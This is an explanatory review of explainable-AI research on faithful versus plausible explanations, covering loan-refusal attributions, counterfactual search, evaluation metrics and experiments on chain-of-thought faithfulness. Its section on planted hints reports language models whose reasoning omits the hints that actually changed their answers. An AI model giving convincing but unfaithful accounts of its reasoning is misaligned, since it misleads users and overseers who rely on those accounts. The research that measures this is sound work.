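# Faithful and plausible explanations of AI models, and the circularity of proxy metrics

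## Explanations of a model's decisions and what makes them faithful

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain why a model produced a particular output. Banks, hospitals and courts use models whose outputs depend on thousands or even billions of learned numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing from those numbers about why, say, a loan application failed. Researchers therefore build methods that reduce a model's behaviour in a given case to something a person can understand.

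The law sometimes requires such an account. A creditor in the United States who refuses a loan must send the applicant a notice of the "principal reasons", and official guidance requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that lawmakers hoped creditors would discriminate less if they had to explain themselves. A notice that gave a harmless reason in place of the real one would defeat that purpose.

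### Three forms of explanation

Suppose a lender's model subtracts an applicant's debt from their income, both in thousands, and approves the loan if the result is at least 25. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 20, so the model rejects the application.

A feature attribution explains the refusal by giving each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a widely used method of this kind. It starts from the model's average output and adds one number per feature to reach the output for a particular case. If the model is a weighted sum of features that vary independently, each number is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. The lender's model has a weight of 1 on income and −1 on debt. If the average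 applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 12, the average score is 28. This applicant's income then contributes −10 and debt contributes +2, which gives a score of 20. SHAP therefore attributes the refusal to income, with debt counting slightly in the applicant's favor.

The average applicant is only one possible point of comparison. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for writing refusal notices that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile instead, as Shanklin and colleagues describe. Suppose the approved profile has an income of 32 and a debt of 5:

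| Compared with | Starting score | Income | Debt | Applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (income 40, debt 12) | 28 | −10 | +2 | 20 |
| Approved profile (income 32, debt 5) | 27 | −2 | −5 | 20 |

The main reason for the refusal is now debt, although the model and the applicant are the same and both rows are arithmetically correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every attribution method depends on choices like this one and that researchers should report those choices alongside the numbers. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

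A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that would have received a different output. For this applicant, it could be "If your income had been 35, you would have got the loan." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this form for automated decisions, partly because a company can provide it without explaining how its model works internally. However, a counterfactual shows only some of the facts on which a decision depends. The example above doesn't mention debt, though cutting the debt to 5 would also have secured the loan. Wachter and colleagues point out that if a counterfactual changes the applicant's race, this is evidence that the decision depended on race, but the absence of such a change isn't evidence that race was irrelevant.

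In free text, the same refusal might read, "Your income is too low for the debt you carry." Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes systems that answer first and then explain, systems that write the explanation first and infer the answer from it, and systems that produce both together. Researchers introduced chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a language model generates before its answer, mainly to get better answers, but it now also serves as an explanation. Free text is flexible but risky because it can include information that was not in the input. "Your employment history is too short" would read just as fluently as a reason for the refusal, even though the lender's model has no data on employment. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) discusses a further worry, that a language model explaining its own output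 generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, with no access to information about how it arrived at that answer.

### Searching for a counterfactual

Anyone can find the income of 35 by hand. For a model with hundreds of inputs a computer has to search, and most search methods descend from the one that Wachter and colleagues published. In its now usual form, the search looks for the changed input x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

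loss(f(x′), y′) + λ · d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input (income 30, debt 10), f(x′) is the model's output for the changed input, and y′ is the target output, a score of 25 in this case. The loss measures how far the output is from the target, usually as a squared difference, and d measures how far the changed input is from the original. The weight λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that distance. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) gives the objective in this general form. In the 2017 paper the weight multiplies the loss instead, so a large weight there has the same effect as a small λ here.

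Many changed inputs would lead to approval, and the choice of distance determines which of them the search returns. If d is the sum of the squared changes, the closest input splits the change evenly, with an income of 32.5 and a debt of 7.5. Wachter and colleagues recommended dividing each absolute change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies between people, and adding up the results. If that deviation is 10 for income and 4 for debt, raising income by 5 gives a distance of 0.5 and cutting debt by 5 gives 1.25, so the search changes only income. Distances of this type tend to concentrate the change in a few features, which makes the result easier to communicate.

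The choice of distance can change the explanation a lot. In the 2017 paper, a small neural network predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, an entrance-exam score and their race. For one student with an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the search looked for a change that would raise the prediction to the average. With plain squared distance, it changed the grade average to 8.4. With the recommended distance, it kept the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

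The result also depends on the weight λ. With λ at 20, the search for the lender's applicant stops at an income of 34, because going on to 35 would take 1 off the loss but add 2 to the distance term. The model still refuses the applicant at 34, so this is not a valid counterfactual, which must get the desired output from the model. With λ at 2, the search gets to 34.9. Wachter and colleagues adjust the weight step by step until the output is close enough to the target. A computer can calculate every term in the sum without anyone judging whether the resulting explanation is good.

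### Faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on language-processing systems, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility, the other standard, is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there. Such an explanation is also easy to produce, because a text generator trained on explanations written by people will produce similar ones, and nothing in that training ties its text to the model that made the prediction.

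Jacovi and Goldberg would ask how faithful an explanation method is for particular models and tasks, or for particular regions of the input. They think it is a mistake to ask only whether a method is faithful. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which means that for some inputs it won't match the model's reasoning. A critic who looks for such an input can expect to find one, and so would judge every method unfaithful. Suppose the lender added a rule that refuses anyone with a debt above 40. "Income minus debt must reach 25" would still be exact for the applicant with a debt of 10 and for most others, but wrong for someone with an income of 90 and a debt of 45.

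The 2020 paper challenged the field to define this idea formally. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a formal definition for feature attributions, in which faithfulness is relative to a stated set of input changes and a stated tolerance. The attribution must predict the effect of those changes to within the tolerance, and the model's training must have covered changes of that kind.

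How accurate an explanation is also depends on what the reader takes it to mean. If the lender's notice lists only "income", one reader may conclude that the refusal depended on income, which is true because a higher income would have brought approval. Another may conclude that an income of 30 was enough for a refusal whatever the debt, which is false because the applicant would have passed with no debt. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a single requirement that leaves such differences in interpretation unresolved, and that this is why formulas for scoring it can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

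Fidelity, a weaker property than faithfulness, is agreement between what an explanation implies and the model's outputs. When the explanation is itself a small model, fidelity is the share of the original model's decisions that it reproduces. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), optimizes fidelity directly. It fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour around a single input, balancing closeness of fit against simplicity.

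A rule can match a model's outputs without describing how the model produced them. Suppose that every applicant in the lender's files has savings equal to income minus debt. The rule "approve when savings reach 25" then reproduces every decision on file, so its fidelity is perfect, even though the model has no data on savings. If a relative then gives the refused applicant 5 thousand to put in the bank, the rule implies approval, but the model still refuses.

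Fidelity cannot separate good counterfactuals from bad ones. Altmeyer and colleagues note that every valid counterfactual agrees with the model by construction, because "valid" means that the model gives it the target output. They trained an image classifier on handwritten digits and used three methods to turn a picture of a nine into a seven. The classifier gave each result a very high probability of being a seven, but the three pictures looked very different from one another.

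Inferring matching reasoning from matching outputs requires an extra premise, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They found that many existing tests rely on this assumption and left the question of its merits open. The savings rule suggests that the assumption is unsafe whenever the test cases come from a narrow set of data. *From Plausible to Actionable* adds that it is hard to apply to language models, which can give different outputs to the same input on different runs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes a more modest approach, requiring that a faithful explanation help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The applicant with the gift from a relative is a related input, and an observer who relied on the savings rule would get that case wrong.

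We can compare an explanation of the lender's model with the truth because we know the model's rule. Usually no true account is known, and secrecy is seldom the reason. Even the small law-school network has 941 weights, by Wachter and colleagues' count, and a person could print them all without learning why it makes the decisions it does. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For similar reasons, nobody can supply a set of correct explanations for training an explanation method.

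When an explanation attributes a refusal to the applicant's postcode, the reader cannot tell whether the explanation method has gone wrong or the model really is using postcodes, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) describe in *Unifying VXAI*. A highly plausible explanation could still be unfaithful too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which concerns systems that describe a model's internal states in words, gives the example of a description of the model as deciding to soften bad news. Researchers rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. For free-text explanations, Sun considers it unclear whether the current tests measure faithfulness or only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another.

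### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted methods for evaluating explanations into three levels by whether people take part and how realistic their task is.

The most demanding level, application-grounded evaluation, tests explanations with real users doing a real task. If a system is meant to help doctors with diagnosis, researchers measure how well doctors diagnose with it and compare that with how well they diagnose using explanations written by other people. A lender could give refused applicants different kinds of explanation and record how many in each group later qualify. These experiments measure whether the system helps with its intended task, but they are slow and expensive.

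Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations on people, but it simplifies the task so that lay participants can replace specialists. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or work out what would have to change for the model to give a different output. For example, a participant who has understood the lender's explanation will predict approval for a new applicant with an income of 33 and a debt of 6.

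Good results with people do not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. The prediction task is less vulnerable to this problem because it checks the explanation against the model's actual outputs, but it measures fidelity rather than faithfulness.

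Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human subjects. Researchers use a quantity they can compute, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of features in an explanation, as a proxy for quality. The counterfactual income of 35 would score well because it changes only one feature and has a distance of 0.5. Computed scores take little effort to produce and are easy to compare. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 relevant publications and sorted their many metrics into 41 groups.

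Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this level of evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the proxy, though they also allowed it when a method was immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. In their account, researchers who show that a new method gives sparser explanations than its rivals are assuming that experiments with people have already justified sparsity as a measure. They listed the question of which proxies suit which real applications as an open problem.

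## What plausibility means: convincing, close or typical of the data

Only people can judge whether an explanation is plausible in the sense of convincing. Researchers also use the word for several properties that a computer can calculate, so that they don't have to ask people, but an explanation can have one of these properties and lack the rest. In their review, Dembinsky and colleagues count 12 of 41 groups of metrics towards plausibility, which they describe as alignment with human expectations. One group checks whether a counterfactual changes only things that a person could change. Others check whether explanations for "car" and "dog" highlight different parts of the same picture, or whether different explanation methods agree with one another.

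### Overlap with what people marked

In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin and colleagues (2023) distinguish a broad sense of plausibility from a narrow one. (XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence.) In the broad sense, people judge how reasonable an explanation is. In the narrow sense, a computer compares the explanation with features that people marked as important beforehand.

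The most familiar score for this comparison is intersection over union. If E is the set of features that the explanation highlights and H is the set that a person marked, the score is

IoU = |E ∩ H| / |E ∪ H|

Suppose a model classifies the review "The car was late and the driver was rude" as negative. An annotator marked "late" and "rude", and the explanation highlights "driver" and "rude". The two selections share one of three distinct words, so the score is one third. A perfect match scores 1. The same formula works for images, with pixels in place of words. Other scores measure whether a highlighted point falls inside the region a person marked, or how closely the explanation's ranking of the features matches a person's. When explanations are free text, researchers often measure how much wording they share with one a person wrote.

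Nauta and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few selected examples, and 58% included a quantitative evaluation. Using that review, Jin and colleagues report that 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation (37.6%) used plausibility as a criterion, the most for any of the twelve criteria. Nauta and colleagues call this criterion coherence and also count agreement with other explanation methods under it, so somewhat fewer than 68 papers may have used human annotations.

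Overlap with human marks doesn't reliably show that an explanation convinces people. In image datasets the marks are often boxes or outlines around an object, which record where the object is but not what makes it recognizable. Jin and colleagues note that some of the "human" marks come from another AI model. Dembinsky and colleagues add that an explanation that highlights the centre of every picture can score well, presumably because the object tends to be there.

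The score can also be low for explanations that people would understand. Jin and colleagues construct an example in which a model identifies a bee from the flowers around it. If a heatmap (a colored overlay that shows which regions influenced the answer) highlights the flowers instead of the bee, the viewer has to guess why. A caption that names the flowers lets the viewer see how the model reached its answer, although the overlap with human marks is still low. The viewer may still find that reason unconvincing, and may well trust the model less after learning about the flowers.

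A low plausibility score also does not mean the explanation is wrong about the model. Nauta and colleagues mention a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow overlaps very little with the animal's outline, but it describes that classifier correctly.

### Distance, sparsity and the right features

Researchers use "plausible" differently again for counterfactuals. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 methods and found four reasons their designers give for calling a counterfactual plausible: it may be close to the original input, change the right features, stay within the distribution of the data, or come from the data itself. The designers mostly rely on intuition for these claims.

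Two measures of closeness are standard:

L1 = Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

L2 = √( Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² )

Here xᵢ is the value of one feature in the original input and x′ᵢ is its value in the counterfactual. L1 adds up the absolute changes. L2 squares them first, so one large change produces a larger distance than several small ones with the same total.

The measures can give very different results for the lender's refused applicant (income 30, debt 10). Suppose the only approved applicant on file with similar figures has an income of 38 and a debt of 8.

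| Counterfactual | L1 distance | L2 distance | Features changed | L1 distance to the approved applicant on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 35, debt 10 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Income 32.5, debt 7.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Income 38, debt 8 | 10 | 8.2 | 2 | 0 |

Changing only the income is best on sparsity, splitting the change is best on L2 distance, and copying the real applicant is best on nearness to the data. The two counterfactuals that stop exactly at the threshold tie on L1 distance. In 2021, Keane and colleagues knew of no user study that showed which distance best matches people's sense of how far apart two cases are.

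The argument for sparse explanations is that people can take in only so much at once. "Two more rooms and a bigger garden" seems to explain a house price better than a list of five changes. But few researchers specify how many features are acceptable, and according to Keane and colleagues, the numbers given by those who do range from one or two to between 8 and 30. The number also depends on what is treated as a feature. Redrawing one stroke of a handwritten digit alters many pixels, but a person sees a single change.

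The right features are usually those the applicant can change. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a score that measures the share of counterfactuals that leave fixed features such as age and sex unchanged and keep the others within set limits. Nauta and colleagues describe a finer version that assigns a penalty to each change. Raising income by 50 thousand has a larger penalty than raising it by 5 thousand, and becoming younger has an infinite one. People have to agree on the fixed features, limits and penalties for every dataset, which is one reason Keane and colleagues proposed no standard metric of this kind.

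Such scores measure whether a counterfactual would be useful as advice, which can differ from how well it explains the decision. A counterfactual that changes the applicant's race gets the worst possible score, yet the applicant may find it a very convincing account of what the lender did.

### Nearness to the data

A search that only minimizes distance can return an input unlike anything in the data. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, describe a common remedy, which is to minimize the same sum of loss and weighted distance but choose the changed input only from a permitted set. Some methods permit any region where the training examples are dense, while Kuhl and colleagues permitted only the training examples themselves. They call the results computationally plausible, to distinguish them from what people find plausible. Computational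 plausibility is a calculated property, usually nearness to the training data, that researchers use as a proxy for plausibility.

The simplest way to measure how typical a counterfactual is of the data is to take its distance to the nearest training example, or its average distance to several of the nearest. However, the same distance can mean different things in different parts of the data. A counterfactual that is 3 away from its nearest neighbours stands out if those neighbours are only 0.5 away from one another, but not if they are 4 apart.

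The local outlier factor allows for this by comparing the density of the data around the counterfactual with the density around its neighbours. In its original form, a value near 1 means that the densities match, and a much higher value indicates an outlier. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) uses a version centred on zero, in which higher values mean more in-distribution. Anyone comparing results across papers therefore has to check which version each one uses.

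A measure called IM1, mostly for images, relies on autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input and then tries to rebuild it, and it does this best for inputs that resemble its training data. Suppose a method has turned a picture of a nine into a seven. Researchers train one autoencoder on sevens and another on nines, have both rebuild the new picture x′, and divide one error by the other:

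IM1 = ‖x′ − AE₇(x′)‖² / ‖x′ − AE₉(x′)‖²

If the error is 4 for the sevens autoencoder and 10 for the nines autoencoder, IM1 is 0.4, and lower is better. Errors of 40 and 100 also give 0.4, even though both autoencoders then reconstruct the picture poorly. A low IM1 shows that the picture is more like a seven than a nine, but not that it looks like a real digit.

Delaney and colleagues distinguish belonging to the data distribution from being close to a prototype, a highly typical member of the target class. An applicant who scores exactly 25 may resemble plenty of people in the lender's files but would not be a typical approved applicant. A search for the closest counterfactual tends to end at such a point because going further adds distance. Some methods try to balance these aims. One that Delaney and colleagues tested minimizes a sum whose terms include L1 and L2 distance, an autoencoder's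 error and the distance to a prototype. Designers often evaluate a method on the property they built it to have, a circularity that Keane and colleagues mention in a footnote.

The surest way to stay within the data is to use a real case. The nearest unlike neighbour is the most similar case in the dataset with a different outcome, like the applicant with an income of 38. Such a case is normally in-distribution, but it may be far from the original if the dataset contains few similar cases. Keane and colleagues propose dividing the average distance of a method's counterfactuals by the average distance of these real neighbours. A method that returned only the real neighbours would score 1, and one that produced closer counterfactuals would score lower, which counts as better. The proposal therefore makes proximity the standard again, based on an assumption that Keane and colleagues say still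 needs testing.

### Accounts from psychology and philosophy

The philosopher David Lewis held that a counterfactual statement invites us to compare the actual world with a possible world in which its condition holds. Kuhl and colleagues read him as saying that plausible counterfactuals come from worlds that differ as little as possible from the actual one. Delaney and colleagues link the emphasis on proximity in computer science to this idea.

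The resemblance is fairly loose. Lewis compared whole worlds, whereas L1 distance compares only the numbers that the model receives. In a world where the applicant earns 5 thousand more, they presumably also changed jobs or won a promotion, but the distance doesn't include those changes.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called a hypothetical event plausible if it is easy to imagine. None of the usual metrics directly measures how easy an event is to imagine. Kuhl and colleagues report that when people imagine how the past could have gone differently, they tend to change recent, exceptional or controllable events. The preference for controllable events gives some support to methods that change only actionable features. The other two preferences are harder to use, because a table of incomes and debts seldom records whether an event was recent or exceptional.

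Louise Connell and Mark Keane, who also led the 2021 survey, consider a scenario plausible if it fits well with what a person already knows. Delaney and colleagues think staying within the distribution is much closer to this account than proximity is. But training data is an imperfect substitute for a person's knowledge. If nobody earning more than 60 thousand has applied to the lender, an income of 80 thousand is out-of-distribution for its model but quite ordinary to most people.

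These accounts disagree about similarity. Kuhl and colleagues cite experiments in which people found a counterfactual event more plausible the more similar it seemed to what had happened. Keane and colleagues say that plausibility tends to depend heavily on knowledge of the subject rather than on similarity itself. Both could be right if people use their knowledge to decide which differences matter. If so, a formula that treats every unit of difference alike would poorly measure the similarity people perceive.

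### Cases where the measures conflict

Keane and colleagues imagine a counterfactual that gives a two-room house 2.312 rooms. It does well on proximity, sparsity and actionability, because it is only 0.312 away from the original, it changes one feature, and an owner can add rooms, but it is meaningless. Distance to the nearest training example might not expose the problem, since the training data could include an otherwise identical two-room house, just 0.312 away. A method that returned only real houses would avoid the problem. A rule that rooms come in whole numbers would too, but somebody who knows about houses has to supply it.

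A counterfactual image can be too close to the original to explain anything. Delaney and colleagues, like Kuhl and colleagues, warn that a change may alter the model's output and still be too slight for a person to notice. The counterfactual then gets an excellent distance score, close to zero, even though the viewer can't tell the two images apart.

In another example, Keane and colleagues show two counterfactuals for an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. One is a real recording of the contrasting class, taken from the dataset, at an L1 distance of 38.29 from the original. The other is a synthetic recording generated with Wachter and colleagues' search method. It is about ten times closer, at a distance of 3.88, and changes less of the signal. However, it contains a sharp spike and falls outside the boundary that a one-class support vector machine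 learned around the training data, whereas the real recording is in-distribution.

A researcher who measured proximity or sparsity would choose the synthetic recording, and one who measured nearness to the data would choose the real one. Keane and colleagues think that neither is likely to be plausible to users. This is their judgement and not the result of a user test, but they might be right. The spike looks like an equipment fault, and the real recording probably differs from the original in so many places that a viewer could not tell which difference mattered. If plausibility depends on prior knowledge, it would also vary with the viewer. A neurologist knows what an ordinary EEG looks like and most patients do not, but a score calculated from the recordings alone would be the same for both.

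## Whether faithfulness and plausibility can be separated

Plausibility is presumably different from faithfulness if a neurologist and a patient can disagree about how convincing an explanation is without disagreeing about the model. Most researchers who discuss both notions agree that they differ. But whether the two "can be separated" involves three questions: whether they differ in meaning, whether explanations often have one without the other in practice, and whether any measurement can pick up one alone. The answers to these questions can differ. For example, height and weight differ in meaning, and a scale measures only weight, but tall people still tend to be heavier.

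### The four combinations

Jacovi and Goldberg hold that an explanation can be faithful or plausible without being both. For example, a second lender's model also subtracts debt from income and approves scores of at least 25, but it refuses everyone whose postcode ends in 7. The model learned this rule from old loan records, and the lender keeps it secret.

Ana has an income of 30, a debt of 10 and a postcode ending in 4. She scores 20, so the model refuses her. Ben has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and a postcode ending in 7. His score of 30 is high enough, but the model refuses him too.

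| | Convincing to the applicant | Not convincing to the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Ana: "Your income is too low for the debt you carry." | Ben: "Your postcode ends in 7." |
| Unfaithful | Ben: "Your income is too low for the debt you carry." | Ben: "You applied on a Tuesday." |

Ana and Ben can receive the same sentence explaining why a lender refused them. Neither knows the lender's threshold, so they may well find the sentence equally convincing, but it is true of Ana's refusal and false of Ben's. Faithfulness and plausibility therefore differ in meaning, whether or not any lender has ever sent a letter like Ben's.

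If Ben believes the false sentence, he may spend a year paying off his debt, only for the model to refuse him again. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) raises the ethical concern that such explanations could spread false beliefs about how a model works.

Hypothetical examples cannot show how often each combination of faithfulness and plausibility occurs. The two properties could nearly always go together, as they tend to when a model relies on the features people expect it to use.

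### Hints that change a language model's answer

Language models are a good place to look for plausible but unfaithful explanations because they produce fluent reasons for almost any answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the usual experiment, in which researchers plant a hint in the question. A model first answers a multiple-choice question after generating a chain of thought. If it picks B, the researchers choose one of the other options at random, say D, and ask again with an added line stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model now picks D, the hint probably changed the answer, since nothing else in the question is different. In these cases only, the researchers check whether the new chain of thought mentions the hint.

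In this design, the researchers can compare the two runs to establish one fact about what influenced the answer, then check the explanation against it, all without seeing inside the model.

According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. They added biasing features to the prompt, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers or an opinion from a supposed expert. These features influenced the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought did not mention the features.

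*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two reasoning models, which are language models trained to produce long chains of thought, with six kinds of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

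Young extended the experiment to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, improperly obtained information about the answer, and a suggestion that the model had given the same answer before. When a hint influenced an answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 35.5% across all the models for hints about an earlier answer. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

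Many users read only the final answer and the short justification that comes with it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the two texts separately for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed one:

| Where words connected with the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
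| Neither | 11.8% |

None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained such a word, although 93% of its reasoning texts did. Someone who read only this model's answers would have had almost no chance of noticing the hints.

Word searches are a crude way to detect whether reasoning acknowledges a hint. The list for one kind of hint includes "source", which can appear for unrelated reasons, and a text may mention the professor without treating the professor's opinion as a reason. In cases with the professor hint, the listed words appeared somewhere more than 97% of the time, but a language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint 53.9% of the time. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart. The exact rates therefore deserve little weight. The claim that omissions are common is much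 safer, because several teams have found them in different models.

These experiments do not test whether people find the texts convincing. The reason to think people would is that the texts usually read like ordinary arguments for the chosen option. Sun likewise warns that a coherent chain of thought may be only an after-the-fact rationalization of an answer.

### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

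Zaman and Srivastava object that an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. A language model's computation involves a huge number of operations, and a few paragraphs of text have to leave out most of them. An explanation that omits the hint could still be accurate in what it includes. They claim only that missing hint words don't prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that every chain of thought is faithful.

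They repeated the hint experiment with three fairly small models. In every setting, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint. They then ran other tests on those chains of thought, including one that replaced the whole text with an ellipsis and checked whether the answer changed, which would mean that the text had contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one.

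They also measured how much of the hint's influence passes through the text. Let p(q, t) be the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer, given a question q and a chain of thought t. The plain question is q and the question with the hint is q′, and the model produced the chains of thought t and t′ for them. Then:

direct effect = p(q′, t) − p(q, t)

indirect effect = p(q, t′) − p(q, t)

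The direct effect is the change in an answer's probability when researchers add the hint but keep the original reasoning. The indirect effect is the change when they leave the hint out of the question but substitute the reasoning the model produced with the hint. Suppose option D has a probability of 0.1 at the start, 0.3 with only the hint added, and 0.4 with only the reasoning replaced. The direct effect is 0.2 and the indirect effect is 0.3. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint.

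This is good evidence that the reasoning influenced the answer, but reasoning can influence an answer and still mislead people about where the answer came from. If the professor's opinion leads the model to write a one-sided argument for D, and the argument then leads it to answer D, a reader who sees only the argument will think the question itself favoured D. That reader would expect the model to pick D without the hint too, but it picked B. Leaving the hint out of the argument therefore matters a great deal by the predictive standard of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

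Their evidence from repeated sampling seems weaker. Zaman and Srivastava ran each question 128 times and estimated the probability that at least one of k chains of thought would mention the hint. If n runs end in the hinted answer and m of those mention the hint, the estimate is

1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, the estimate for the model Gemma-3-4B came close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. They infer that many of the omissions reflect incomplete explanations, and they attribute much of this to tight limits on length.

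However, this estimate cannot fall as k grows. If every run had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 runs would be 89%, and a user normally reads only one run. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if mentions were due to chance, the estimate should grow similarly for every kind of hint, but it stayed almost flat for hints in metadata or visual marks. Different chances per run could produce the same contrast, though, since a 0.1% chance per run gives less than a 2% chance of a mention in 16 runs. Chen and colleagues also found that chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of space.

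The language model that looked for mentions of the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the texts it flagged mentioned the hint, and it found only 31% of the actual mentions. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the ellipsis test on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held.

They also argue that the hint experiment is close to a plausibility test, because researchers decide in advance which factor the explanation has to mention. This seems only partly right. Researchers do choose the factor, but they require the explanation to mention it because it changed the answer, whether or not people would find it a convincing reason. For example, an explanation has to mention a black square next to an option if the square changed the answer, just as it would have to mention a professor's opinion.

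Highlighted words provide evidence that does not depend on how we treat omissions. Sun compared highlights of single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. Comprehensiveness, one test of faithfulness, measures how far the model's confidence in its answer falls when the highlighted words are removed. Pairs of phrases did best on most of the properties Sun examined, but they showed a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with the words people had marked.

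Faithfulness and plausibility can sometimes improve together. Sun also used highlights to guide language models in writing free-text explanations. The explanations improved on tests of faithfulness, and people generally rated them as less redundant and better overall. How much the two properties diverge therefore seems to depend on the model, the task and the form of explanation.

### What readers understand and what they infer

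Another objection is that an explanation has to explain something to somebody, so it may seem odd to judge its faithfulness without considering people at all.

The objection shows that an explanation has to be intelligible, which is a weaker requirement than plausibility. Ben understands "Your postcode ends in 7" but doesn't believe that a bank would work that way. The two requirements are easy to confuse, partly because some definitions combine them. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* treats human understandability as a component of plausibility, and Sun describes a plausible explanation as one that appears understandable. Under definitions like these, a plausible explanation has to be intelligible but can still be false.

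A harder problem is that readers may draw false conclusions from an accurate explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examine systems that classify a text in two steps. A selector picks some of the words, and a predictor then classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had generally accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor received nothing else.

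Jacovi and Goldberg describe a film review that calls a movie about the history of Iran interesting but complains that it is too short. The model has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews. Its selector, which developers trained to pick the words that people would highlight, classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes only the word "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor then classifies the review as negative too. The predictor did receive only "disappointed", but a reader will conclude that the complaint decided the outcome. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have made the classification positive.

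The selector can also pass on its decision through the pattern of the highlights, for instance by selecting commas for one class and full stops for another. To test whether this could happen in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict a system's decisions from the positions of the highlights, without the words. On a set of film reviews with two classes, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the classifier was right 69% of the time for one system but only 54% for another. They note that this shows only that nothing in the design prevents the predictors from relying on the positions, not that they did so.

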